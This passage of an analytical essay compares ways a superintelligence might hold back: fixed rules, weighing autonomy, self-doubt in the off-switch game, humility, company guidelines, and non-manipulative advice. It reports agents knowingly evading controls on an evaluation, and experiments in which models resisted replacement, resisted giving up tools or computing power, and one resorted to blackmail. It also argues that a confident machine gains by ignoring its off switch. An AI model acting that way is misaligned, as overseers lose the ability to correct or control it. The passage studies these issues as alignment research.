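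The 2026 paper briefly mentions another use of the measure that comes closer to restraint. The machine could pursue some other task on condition that people's long-term power never falls below its starting level. It would then have no reason to keep enlarging their options forever. It might still have to intervene constantly if an epidemic or a war reduced their power. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the condition may be impossible to meet. A lower minimum would make it easier to meet and leave people more room to lose power through their own decisions.

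## Fixed rules, respect for autonomy, or self-doubt as the source of restraint

A machine that maximizes people's power nearly always has another reason to act, so its restraint has to come from some other part of its design. It could follow unbreakable rules, weigh people's autonomy against other goods, or doubt its own judgement enough to leave decisions to others. These designs behave most differently when the machine is confident that interfering would do good.

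### Rules that hold even when breaking them would help

Suppose a militia commander is about to force five villagers to fight for him, but would let them go if his daughter Mara, who left home to study, came back. A superintelligence can't stop him directly, but it could protect the villagers' choices by overriding Mara's, playing on her guilt so skilfully that she returned.

If the machine aims to minimize the number of overridden choices, it manipulates Mara, because that overrides one choice instead of five. A machine under a side constraint discards every plan in which it would itself override someone's choice, then picks the best of the rest, so it leaves Mara alone and the commander takes the villagers.

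Nozick called the minimizing view a "utilitarianism of rights". He saw that refusing to commit one violation to prevent several can look irrational. He answered that people lead separate lives, so the villagers' gain does not make up for Mara's loss. The philosopher Frances Kamm adds that if it were permissible to use Mara this way, it would be permissible to use anyone, including each of the villagers. The villagers would then be safer from the commander but less safe from the machine. They may still complain that the machine put avoiding its own wrongdoing ahead of protecting them.

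However, the minimizing view is a poor source of restraint. People override one another's choices every day in families, offices and parliaments, and a machine that aimed to reduce the number of such cases would have a reason to intervene in all of them. A side constraint limits only the machine's own conduct. It also needn't prevent the machine from using force against the commander, because Nozick allowed force against aggressors.

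### Gaps in the wording and ways around it

Members of the forum LessWrong discussed fixed rules in March 2011, in a thread called *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* One commenter imagined a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and a rule against making more than 10,000 a day. It could delete the rule or build other machines without it. It could also make giant paperclips that break up into millions of small ones, or spin the Earth so fast that a day lasts a fraction of a second. Another commenter compared two businessmen who have to pay half their earnings in tax. One wants only money, so he looks for tax shelters. The other doesn't look for them because he also wants to pay his taxes.

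A benevolent superintelligence bound by a fixed rule has a reason to look for ways around it, because it cares about people. Suppose it may never talk anyone out of a decision, and a man has refused an operation that would save his life. The machine could keep to the rule and still arrange for an old friend to visit him and plead with him.

Several people in the thread defended safeguards. One pointed out that designers can build the limit into the goal itself, for example by rewarding the machine for each paperclip it makes up to ten a day. The machine would then gain nothing from tricks with giant paperclips, though the commenter thought it might still wipe out all life to protect its factory. Another argued that no safeguard can be perfect, so safeguards should be judged by how much they change the probability of disaster.

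Putting a rule into a machine's goal doesn't prevent harms the rule leaves out. A machine told not to murder could encase people in carbonite, which would keep them alive but out of its way. The commenter who gave this example also imagined a list of rules written by ancient Romans, who wouldn't have thought of harmful radiation and wouldn't have banned slavery because they kept slaves. A list written today of ways a machine must not interfere with people would probably have similar gaps.

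Two permitted acts can also add up to a forbidden one. A commenter recalled Isaac Asimov's robots that may not kill but may let people die. Such a robot could put someone in mortal danger, knowing it could save them, and then let them die. Another reader explained that a character in the story "Little Lost Robot" only speculates about this. Rules can be too strict as well, since most people would want a machine to disable a gunman to prevent a massacre, even if it normally may not disable anyone.

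Yudkowsky had discussed these problems in *Creating Friendly AI* ten years earlier. He pictured a wish as a region of possible interpretations, with those that fulfil its spirit near the centre and those that fulfil only its letter at the edges. A resentful genie deliberately picks an interpretation near the edge, and a golem may end up there because it can't tell the difference. People who keep adding exceptions are trying to defend themselves against a mind that doesn't share their purpose. Someone who decides to cross the street doesn't need a clause against paving it over, because the decision comes from their own understanding of what they want. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to have that understanding instead of a list of exceptions.

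He also thought people were wrong to expect safety from absolute rules. A vow without exceptions helps people resist temptation, but an AI needn't have such temptations, so making its rule unconditional would leave the rule "context-insensitive and not one bit stronger".

Yudkowsky did allow absolute rules for an immature AI. If an AI is more likely to break a rule by mistake than for a good reason, it does better never to break it. His example was a rule against hiding anything from its programmers. If a young AI would see 100 occasions for breaking the rule and be right about 30 of them, a firm rule prevents 70 mistakes but also blocks the 30 justified exceptions. Once the AI has matured enough to be right 99 times out of 100, the same rule prevents one mistake and blocks 99 justified exceptions, so it is worth keeping only if that one mistake would be terrible. Yudkowsky suggested that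 the rule could lapse once the AI had greater than human intelligence plus a healthy margin of error. Restraint based on such rules would therefore end at about the time the AI became a superintelligence.

Some recent AI agents have broken rules they understood. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) describes an independent investigation of OpenAI agents that got around the controls on a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of the agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical", but took part because they thought it would be broadly useful. These agents were neither superintelligent nor reliably benevolent, but they weighed a rule against the expected benefits of breaking it, which a side constraint is supposed to prevent.

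### When every act might break the rule

Almost anything a superintelligence does could override someone's choice. A weather forecast, for example, might frighten a couple into cancelling their wedding. If the superintelligence is forbidden to take even the smallest risk of this, it can do almost nothing.

Even if the rule permitted only acts with a small chance of overriding someone's choice, say just below one in a million, a superintelligence that performed ten million such acts a day would override about ten choices a day on average. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this difficulty for absolute moral rules in 2006, pointing out that two acts can each be safe enough to permit but too risky together. A limit on the day's total risk would make the superintelligence ration forecasts, much as a guardian that capped the total risk of extinction might have to ration experiments.

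Designers could instead limit the rule to choices that the machine deliberately overrides. It could then give forecasts even if they might affect someone's wedding. But much of a superintelligence's influence would come from side effects that it foresees but doesn't intend. If it designed a cheap new city and millions of people moved there, their old towns might die, even though it never meant to override anyone's choice. A rule narrow enough to avoid paralyzing the machine would not restrict this kind of influence.

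### Autonomy as one good among others

A machine that weighs autonomy against other goods can still act when its help would slightly reduce people's autonomy, because it can accept a small loss for a large benefit. But a superintelligence can nearly always offer a large benefit, so this weighing could justify many such losses.

Suppose a superintelligence counts overriding a person's major choice as equal to a loss of 10 years of life. A woman refuses a treatment that would give her 500 more years. The machine calculates that treating her against her will produces a net gain of 490 years, so it treats her. Raising the weight to 1,000 years would protect her only until the machine discovers a treatment that would add more than 1,000. Any finite weight has this problem, and it gets worse as the machine becomes more capable.

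The benefits could also go to other people. Ten years is about 3,652 days, so the machine would override her choice if doing so gave one extra day to each of 3,653 others.

One repair is to give autonomy absolute priority, so that the machine considers other goods only when two options are equally good for autonomy. No number of extra years could then outweigh the woman's refusal. But the machine would also let a million people suffer severe pain to avoid a trivial restriction on one person's choices. Almost every act affects somebody's autonomy slightly, so ties would be rare and the machine would hardly ever consider people's health or happiness.

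A less extreme rule would have the machine respect people's choices until the stakes reached some threshold, say 10,000 years of life, and override them above that. Nozick left open whether side constraints should give way to prevent a moral catastrophe, and many philosophers think they should. But any exact threshold is arbitrary, and it is strange that one more day of life could make it right to force someone. A superintelligence would also reach the threshold often. If it could give everyone 500 extra years, a policy that affected only 20 people would involve 10,000 years of life.

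Counting only the disasters the machine prevents, and not the improvements it could make, would help. The designers would then have to choose a baseline, since people who die at 90 when they could have lived to 590 might count as victims of a disaster. Not adding up small benefits to different people would also help. Then one extra day each for 3,653 people would never outweigh one person's major choice, because none of them has nearly as much at stake.

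The most promising repair treats autonomy as part of what makes a benefit good for someone. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nothing adds to the value of a person's life unless that person endorses it. On this view, the machine would multiply the benefit by how much the woman endorses it. If she doesn't endorse it at all, the value of the 500 years is zero, and would still be zero if the treatment were better.

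Requiring endorsement fits religion, marriage and careers well, since it's hard to see how a forced conversion could improve someone's spiritual life. It fits pain relief less well, because a delirious patient who refuses morphine still seems better off with it. The machine could also act first and obtain the endorsement later. The woman may be delighted with her treatment after twenty years, so the machine would have to count only what she endorsed before it acted, without pressure from the machine. The requirement also protects her only from being overridden for her own benefit. If her refusal to sell her house prevents a hospital from being built, the machine could still override her, because the future patients will gladly endorse their treatment.

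The table shows when the machine would override one person's major choice under each approach. It assumes that there has been no prior pressure on anyone, that the threshold is 10,000 years, and that the last approach still gives autonomy a weight of 10 years when other people benefit.

| Approach | 500 extra years for the person who refuses | One extra day for each of 3,653 others | Saving a billion lives |
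|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 10 years | Overrides | Overrides | Overrides |
| Absolute priority | Doesn't | Doesn't | Doesn't, unless the deaths count as a greater loss of autonomy |
| Threshold | Doesn't | Doesn't | Overrides |
| Benefits need endorsement | Doesn't | Overrides | Overrides |

Combining a threshold with Dworkin's condition seems better than using either alone. The condition stops the machine from forcing improvements on people, however powerful it becomes, and the threshold stops it from taking away their choices to give others small benefits.

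### Doubt that fades with learning

Fixed rules and the weight given to autonomy would matter less if the machine doubted its own conclusions. Russell's machines, which are never completely sure what people want, have a reason to let people stop them. He and three colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In the game, a robot with a plan can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch the robot off.

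Suppose the plan is worth 10 if the person wants it and −10 if they don't, while switching off is worth 0. If the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the plan is bad, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, a person who never makes mistakes will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The table shows how these values change as the robot learns.

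| Chance that the plan is bad | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the person never errs, the robot never loses by waiting for their decision, but it gains less as it becomes surer that its plan is good. If the person can err, a robot that is sure enough does better to ignore the switch. Suppose *p* is the chance that the plan is bad and *e* is the chance that the person errs. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − *p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(1 − 2*p*), so waiting is better only when *p* is greater than *e*. The robot therefore defers only while it is more likely than the person to be wrong, which would seldom be true of a superintelligence.

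One reply is that a machine that knows what people want is harmless, because it will do what they would have approved. That may answer worries about safety, but people would no longer be deciding anything. A better reply is that people often want to decide for themselves, and a machine that fully understood them would know this. It would then hold back out of respect for their autonomy instead of self-doubt, and it would need some safeguard against overriding their wish to decide when doing so would bring large benefits.

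Another reply is that the machine's doubt about what people want will never disappear, because people's preferences change and they have no settled views about things they haven't experienced. This is probably true, but the people who can switch the machine off face the same uncertainty. If the machine is wrong less often than they are, its doubt no longer gives it a reason to defer to them.

Designers could instead set a minimum level of doubt. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a machine of this type can become confident and wrong if its programmers gave it a mistaken model of what people might want, so some permanent doubt about the model seems sensible. But if the machine's judgement were right 999 times in 1,000, a 5% minimum for doubt would make it hold a false belief about itself, and Yudkowsky has warned against designs that depend on false beliefs.

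In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that many familiar reasons for caution about controlling things, such as ignorance and weakness, may largely disappear as minds become more capable. For example, people who think central planning failed because the planners knew too little may wonder whether it would work with better AI. Carlsmith also mentions traditions of pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances, which give people a reason to share power that doesn't depend entirely on the ruler being incompetent.

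### Humility without much doubt

The superintelligence in *Humble Superintelligence* has more than one source of restraint. Schwitzgebel thinks humility leads to caution and to seeking other people's support, which he calls multilaterality. He thinks designers could also instil caution and multilaterality directly.

His professor stays humble about Kant partly by imagining an expert who disagrees. A superintelligence could similarly imagine another superintelligence that disagrees with it. This would help if the machine had overlooked something, but a machine that had already considered every serious objection could imagine the critic and still be confident. Jared Harris, the commenter who criticized the Daoist version, instead described the professor as looking for a way in which the student's remark might be true or at least illuminating. The professor can do this however much he knows,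 because it's a way of treating students as well as a judgement about his own reliability.

Schwitzgebel also gives a reason to expect that superintelligences would remain uncertain about the consequences of their actions. To predict what another superintelligence will do, one might have to reproduce all of its reasoning, which it can't do if both are thinking at full capacity and responding to each other. Neither could then foresee the results of a major intervention in time. This argument applies only if there are at least two superintelligences, so it gives no reason to expect restraint from a singleton.

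His case for small steps draws on Edmund Burke, who argued against the French Revolution that existing institutions had at least survived the test of time. A cautious superintelligence would try a small change, wait to see how people reacted, and then reassess. It would often decline to do what it thought best because that would be too disruptive.

The requirement to seek support seems the most durable part of the proposal. A machine that needs people's approval to act stays just as restrained as it learns, because the requirement applies even when the machine is right. But the requirement is close to a side constraint and has the usual problems of wording. Designers would have to decide whose approval counts, how many objectors can block a plan, and what the machine should do when a flood will arrive before anyone can vote. Schwitzgebel rules out manipulation and wants the machine to present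 both sides of an argument fairly, without which it could get approval for almost anything.

### What AI companies ask of current models

AI companies already combine rules with judgement in their guidelines for how models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules come first, and developers and users can't override them. Below those are defaults that developers or users can change, and the model must use judgement where instructions are unclear. OpenAI also tells its models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, which rules out much of what a machine that minimized violations would do.

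Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, relies more on judgement. According to Habdank, Anthropic aims to train the model "at the level of identity, character, values, and personality" instead of giving it instructions without reasons. The constitution still contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These work like Nozick's side constraints, in that Claude must never help with an attack using such weapons but isn't directed to prevent attacks by any available means. Anthropic limits the prohibitions to flagrant cases, which keeps them from paralysing Claude, and notes that Claude can always satisfy all of them by refusing. It wants Claude to keep to them even when Claude can't immediately answer an argument against them, and admits that a prohibition may occasionally turn out to be wrong.

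Outside these prohibitions, Claude has to weigh autonomy against other considerations. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic generally wants Claude to lean towards respecting their choice. Anthropic also wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, partly because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. But it doesn't want this priority to depend on Claude doubting its own judgement. This directly addresses the problem of fading deference, although Anthropic wrote the document for models that people can still correct, and expects to give them more autonomy as trust grows.

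### An experiment on virtue and obedience

How much a model should trust its own judgement is partly an empirical question. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on three short constitutions and compared their behaviour. An AI criticized and rewrote draft answers according to written principles, and the models then learned from the rewritten answers.

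The "virtuous" constitution, which drew on Aristotle's ethics, instructed the model to evaluate every instruction, respect itself, and regard excellent reasoning as its own ultimate good. The "subordinate" constitution drew on Aristotle's account of natural slaves and instructed the model to accept human authority and leave final goals to people. A "generic" constitution called for ordinary helpfulness and harmlessness.

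Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements on topics such as acquiring power or avoiding human oversight. They counted an answer as risky if the same attitude in a superintelligence would increase the danger to humanity. They also tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests. For two larger models, they also simulated workplaces in which they either told the model about a decision that affected it, such as a plan to replace it or restrict its access to tools, or ordered it to do something harmful. The "helpful-only" models in the table had no constitution.

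| Base model and test | Helpful-only | Generic | Virtuous | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: risky answers | 64.7% | 37.1% | 53.5% | 15.4% |
| Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered | 94.2% | 15.8% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B: risky answers | 49.8% | Not tested | 49.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B: acted against the decision | 54.3% | Not tested | 51.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B: carried out the harmful order | 17.5% | Not tested | 8.5% | 63.0% |
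| Mistral Large: risky answers | 60.3% | Not tested | 51.1% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Large: acted against the decision | 51.6% | Not tested | 42.5% | 20.2% |
| Mistral Large: carried out the harmful order | 78.2% | Not tested | 63.3% | 82.9% |

The clearest result is that, on all three base models, the subordinate version resisted people least but did more harm at their request than the virtuous version. The difference in harm was largest on Qwen3.5-35B, where the subordinate version carried out harmful orders more than seven times as often as the virtuous version.

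The evidence that virtue itself is dangerous is weaker, and it is strongest for Mistral-7B. When Del Pinal and colleagues started from a generic model that gave risky answers 32.3% of the time, further training on the virtuous constitution raised this to 52.9%, while the subordinate constitution lowered it to 14.6%. On the larger models, however, the virtuous version did not give risky answers more often than the helpful-only one, and it acted against decisions slightly less often. In one other test, on Qwen3.5-35B, a simulated colleague pressed the model over several turns to give up something such as computing power or control of a process. There the virtuous version did resist more, averaging 5.95 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.83 for the helpful-only model and 3.85 for the subordinate one.

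The scoring also counts some fairly innocent behaviour as risky. Wanting to be more creative is one of the 13 categories of risky attitude. A model that politely asked its employer to reconsider a decision was counted as acting against the employer, as was a model that resorted to blackmail. A restrained superintelligence might well ask people to reconsider and then accept their answer.

Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that virtuous superintelligences might let people flourish, but point out that this "would not be entirely up to us". Their virtuous constitution gives the model independence without requiring restraint, and contains no principle about leaving people's decisions to them. Their subordinate constitution prescribes deference and discourages independent moral judgement. A more relevant test would use a constitution with instructions to refuse harmful orders, state objections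 openly, and still give up control when people with the right to decide asked for it.

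## Whether choices made on superhuman advice are free

A superintelligence that can only give advice may still need rules about when to hold back, even though people make every decision. It can't treat a patient against her will or overrule a town's vote, but it might foresee how people would respond to anything it told them. It could then settle a decision by choosing what to say.

### Choosing the words

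Suppose Ines has to choose between becoming a musician and becoming an engineer, and asks a superintelligence to help her think about it. It could give any of four honest answers, which contain the same accurate facts about both careers and differ only in which come first. It could also stay silent. The table gives invented figures for how likely she is to choose music in each case.

| What the adviser does | Chance that she chooses music |
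|---|---|
| Begins with pay and job security | 20% |
| Begins with the training each career needs | 40% |
| Stays silent | 50% |
| Begins with an ordinary working day | 60% |
| Begins with what older people regret never having tried | 80% |

If a superhuman adviser wants a woman to become an engineer rather than a musician, it begins with pay. If it wants her to become a musician, it begins with regrets. Without lying or leaving anything out, its choice of opening can change her likelihood of choosing either career by 60 percentage points. An adviser with no preference must still choose an opening, knowing how each one will probably affect her decision.

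Let *p*(*w*) be the chance that she chooses music after the adviser uses wording *w*. The adviser's power over her decision is the highest *p* minus the lowest. If the adviser can predict her perfectly, every *p* is either 0 or 1, so its choice of wording determines her career unless every *p* is the same.

The percentages may only reflect what the adviser doesn't know about Ines. A slightly worse predictor might be unable to tell her apart from 1,000 other people. If 200 of them would choose music after reading the opening about pay, and 800 would after reading the opening about regrets, then at least 600, and possibly all 1,000, would choose differently depending on which opening they read. A perfect predictor could pick the career of each of those people by choosing which opening to show them.

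A rule of honesty doesn't always determine what the adviser should say, even about a single fact. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) discusses predictions that influence what they predict, such as an election forecast that changes who votes. Suppose that hearing "you will probably become a musician" gives Ines an 80% chance of becoming a musician, and hearing "you will probably become an engineer" gives her an 80% chance of becoming an engineer. Either forecast would be accurate once she had heard it.

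Under the test that *Free to Optimize* applies to the $250 gift, whether Ines chose freely depends on what the adviser would have said if she had leaned the other way. An adviser set on engineering would have looked for another opening that worked, so her leanings would have made little difference. An adviser that always lists careers alphabetically would have given the same answer, and her leanings would have decided her choice.

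### Three accounts of free choice

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that autonomous people need the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Ines can plan and has two real careers open to her, so her autonomy depends on whether she is independent. Raz thought that manipulation leaves people's options alone but distorts how they reach decisions, and that it subjects one person's will to another's. An article on salaries that Ines happened to see in a newspaper might have moved her just as much, but nobody would have been directing her. On Raz's account, she therefore seems less independent when the adviser picks an opening for its effect, even if she reads the same words. His account leaves open which influences count as manipulation.

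John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a different kind of test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Roughly, people are responsible for what they do if they decide in a way that is their own and that responds to reasons. Ines probably passes, because if she had learned that every orchestra was about to close, she would have chosen engineering whichever facts the adviser presented first. The order of the facts also influences her, even though it isn't a reason for either career, but the test doesn't require her to respond only to reasons.

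Better reasoning wouldn't fully protect her either. "Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone who controls what a perfectly rational person finds out can often steer her. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 30% chance that music would suit her better, and will choose it if that chance reaches 50%. The adviser designs an aptitude test that everyone suited to music passes, along with three in seven of those who aren't, and tells her exactly how it works. Out of 100 people in her position, 60 would pass, and music would suit 30 of them. A pass therefore raises her estimate to 50%, and she chooses music. The test gives her a 60% chance of choosing music, compared with 30% under a perfect test, even though she makes no mistake.

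Derk Pereboom's manipulation cases, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), challenge the idea that responding to reasons is enough to make someone responsible. A man called Plum murders someone for selfish reasons. In one version, neuroscientists control his brain from moment to moment. In the others, they programmed him at the start of his life, a strict upbringing made him selfish, or ordinary physical causes determined everything he did. Plum weighs his reasons the same way each time. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control him, that no step from one version to the next makes a relevant difference, and that he therefore isn't responsible in the ordinary case either.

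We could build a similar series of cases for Ines. In the first, an adviser alters her neurons. In the second, the adviser picks its words. In the third, a shrewd teacher knows which stories move her, and in the last, she opens a newspaper by chance. Anyone who thinks the newspaper leaves her free and the altered neurons don't has to identify a difference between them. The most plausible difference is whether somebody else selects the result. The newspaper would have contained the same article if she had been a different person, but the adviser would have changed its words. The teacher also selects the result to some extent, but most teachers predict their students' reactions badly and so leave more of the result to the student, which makes the loss of freedom a matter of degree.

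Pereboom's argument is about whether people deserve blame, so someone who accepts it can still object to an adviser that selects careers. Like Frankfurt's Jones, Ines could be responsible for her decision and still have had no power over what she decided.

### Reasons, manipulation and dependence

An adviser that never changed anyone's mind would be useless, so influence alone isn't objectionable. It matters whether the adviser intends the influence. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it get what it values. An adviser meets that condition if it mentions pay first in order to make Ines an engineer, but not if it does so because its files happen to be in that order.

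But a doctor who explains what smoking does to the lungs also intends her patient to stop. She isn't manipulating him, because the damage is a reason to stop and her explanation would work just as well if he knew why she gave it. The adviser could test its own advice the same way, by telling Ines that it began with regrets because this would probably make her choose music. If she then discounts the opening and changes her mind, hearing the regrets first had persuaded her; otherwise, the facts probably did. The test is imperfect, because a superintelligence could also foresee how she would take the explanation.

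People can become dependent on advice without being manipulated. Someone might understand and agree with every recommendation for twenty years, then find she can't choose a career or even a holiday without help. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who work with diagnostic AI. Senior doctors lose skills they no longer practise, junior doctors learn to look for what the AI detects, and neither group catches the errors it misses.

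*Who's in Charge?* does not treat every lost skill as a loss of power. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, but they can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation. This argument is weaker for decisions about how to live, because handing those over also means handing over the work of figuring out what you care about.

The same study looked for signs of such losses in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models rated each conversation for its potential to give the user false beliefs, replace the user's value judgements, or lead to actions that didn't fit the user's values. The most common severe rating was for potential false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three, compared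 with fewer than 1% of those about software.

Evidence of actual harm was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to mention it.

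Much of this harm need not carry over to a benevolent and competent superintelligence, which wouldn't confirm anyone's delusions. It could still write people's love letters if they asked, and write them much better. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so people's satisfaction with an adviser is poor evidence that they are still making their own decisions. The study examined conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent over the years.

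### How persuasive current systems are

The best evidence that AI can influence people more effectively than skilled humans comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

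| Human persuaders | Points of agreement gained over the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so that row doesn't add up to the same total as the others. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

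The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when claims were false.

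Most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, 2,782 of them re-rated the policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

These results show that persuasion can exceed what human experts achieve, but not that an AI can choose a person's career by rearranging true sentences. The AI was instructed to persuade and wasn't restricted to true claims, and it shifted views by an average of about 13 points on a policy that many people may not have cared much about. At human speed, it showed no special talent for finding the right words. Ines's problem depends on that talent and on an ability to predict individuals, which the experiments didn't measure.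 A superintelligence might have both, but nobody can estimate from these data how much more persuasive its best honest wording would be than its worst.

The experiments suggest that limiting how much an adviser writes, and how fast, would be an easy precaution for present systems. Labelling its messages as AI-generated may help less, since labels didn't make such messages less persuasive in earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

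### When advice changes what people want

Ines's values will probably change with her career, which makes it harder to say what good advice would be. Suppose she would rate the two lives as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Values she judges by | Life as a musician | Life as an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has now | 8 | 5 |
| Those she would have as a musician | 7 | 2 |
| Those she would have as an engineer | 3 | 9 |

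Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a mathematical model for such cases. A standard model gives a person one fixed reward function, which scores what happens. Theirs gives the person a different reward function *R*_θ for each state of mind θ, and the machine's actions can change θ. A machine influences someone if its policy π makes any sequence of states of mind more or less likely than it would be if the machine did nothing:

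*P*(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ *P*(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

They compared eight objectives a machine might have in this situation. The table applies each one to Ines. Silence, which leaves a 50% chance of music, counts as inaction.

| What the adviser tries to satisfy | What it does |
|---|---|
| Her values at each moment | Steers her to engineering, since 9 beats 7 over a long career |
| Her values at the end | Steers her to engineering |
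| Her values now | Steers her to music |
| The values she would probably have had without advice | Steers her to engineering, by 5.5 to 5 |
| Her values at each moment, without altering how they develop | Keeps the chance of music at 50% |
| Her immediate reaction | Gives the answer she will like best |
| A set of values that the designers picked | Steers her to whatever those values favour |
| Every set of values she might come to have, compared with inaction | Keeps the chance of music at 50% |

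Carroll and colleagues concluded that every objective either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Rewarding a machine for satisfying people's values at each moment can reward it for replacing those values. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100, so the machine's total is positive by the third. Going by someone's present values has the opposite fault. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that followed his original ambition would keep him writing anyway.

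Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective in the table, which permits only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could come to have. For Ines, silence is worth 6.5 by her present values and 6 by an engineer's. Any advice that makes music more likely is worth less than 6 by an engineer's values, and any that makes engineering more likely is worth less than 6.5 by her present ones. The adviser therefore may not do anything that changes her chances of either, even if it knows something she would badly want to hear.

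Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem. But human advice may be acceptable partly because it is so unreliable. A friend who gives career advice can rarely foresee who you will become, let alone choose among several versions of you.

### Advice that disregards its own effect

An adviser could instead choose its words without taking account of how they will change the listener's decision. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, worked out how to train a machine in roughly this way. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want from it and easy for a deliberate effort to do harm there. People's political beliefs are an example. The machine scores each action as if the delicate part had turned out the way it would have after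 some default action:

score of *a* = *U*(*a*, *Z*_default)

Here *U* is the total reward, *a* is the action, and *Z*_default is what the delicate part would have been anyway.

Suppose the adviser gets up to 10 points for clarity and 10 more if Ines becomes an engineer, because her country needs engineers. If it opens with pay, it scores 6 for clarity and she has an 80% chance of becoming an engineer. Another opening scores 8 for clarity and leaves the chance at 50%. An ordinary maximizer opens with pay, because that gives 6 + 8 = 14 expected points and the other opening gives 8 + 5 = 13. A machine with a path-specific objective uses the default chance of 50% for both openings, so it compares 6 + 5 = 11 with 8 + 5 = 13 and chooses the clearer one.

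The machine then has no incentive to steer her, but it can still do so by accident. If the opening about pay had been the clearest, the machine would have used it, and she would probably have become an engineer. Farquhar and colleagues accept such side effects where the delicate part is stable, meaning that undirected influence seldom does harm. They compare this with a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling. Political beliefs might be stable while people hear from many sources that push in different directions. They would be less stable if one adviser talked to everybody, because the same accidental slant would reach the whole population.

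Experiments alone also can't identify the effects the method needs beyond a single step, so in a long conversation the adviser would have to rely on its own model of what Ines would otherwise have decided.

The main drawback of having a benevolent adviser ignore how its words affect a person's choice is that the advice was supposed to help her choose. Such an adviser would have no reason to tell a musician that the orchestra she hopes to join is nearly bankrupt. Designers could give it a reason by rewarding it for telling her whatever is relevant and making sure she understands it. This seems the right kind of target, since the adviser could meet it equally well whichever career she chose. Someone would still have to define relevance without building in a view about which career is better.

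### Advice only on request

Waiting for people to ask would at least stop a superintelligence from giving unrequested advice on personal matters such as marriage. It would also prevent a harm that Yudkowsky describes in *Devil's Offers*, part of his fun theory series. He once believed that "a benevolent superintelligence ought to go around offering people lots of options" and do as they asked, but he came to regard this as a mistake because some options are more dangerous than the people choosing can tell. *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, a reader's summary, gives the examples of customized drugs and an easy escape into permanent virtual reality.

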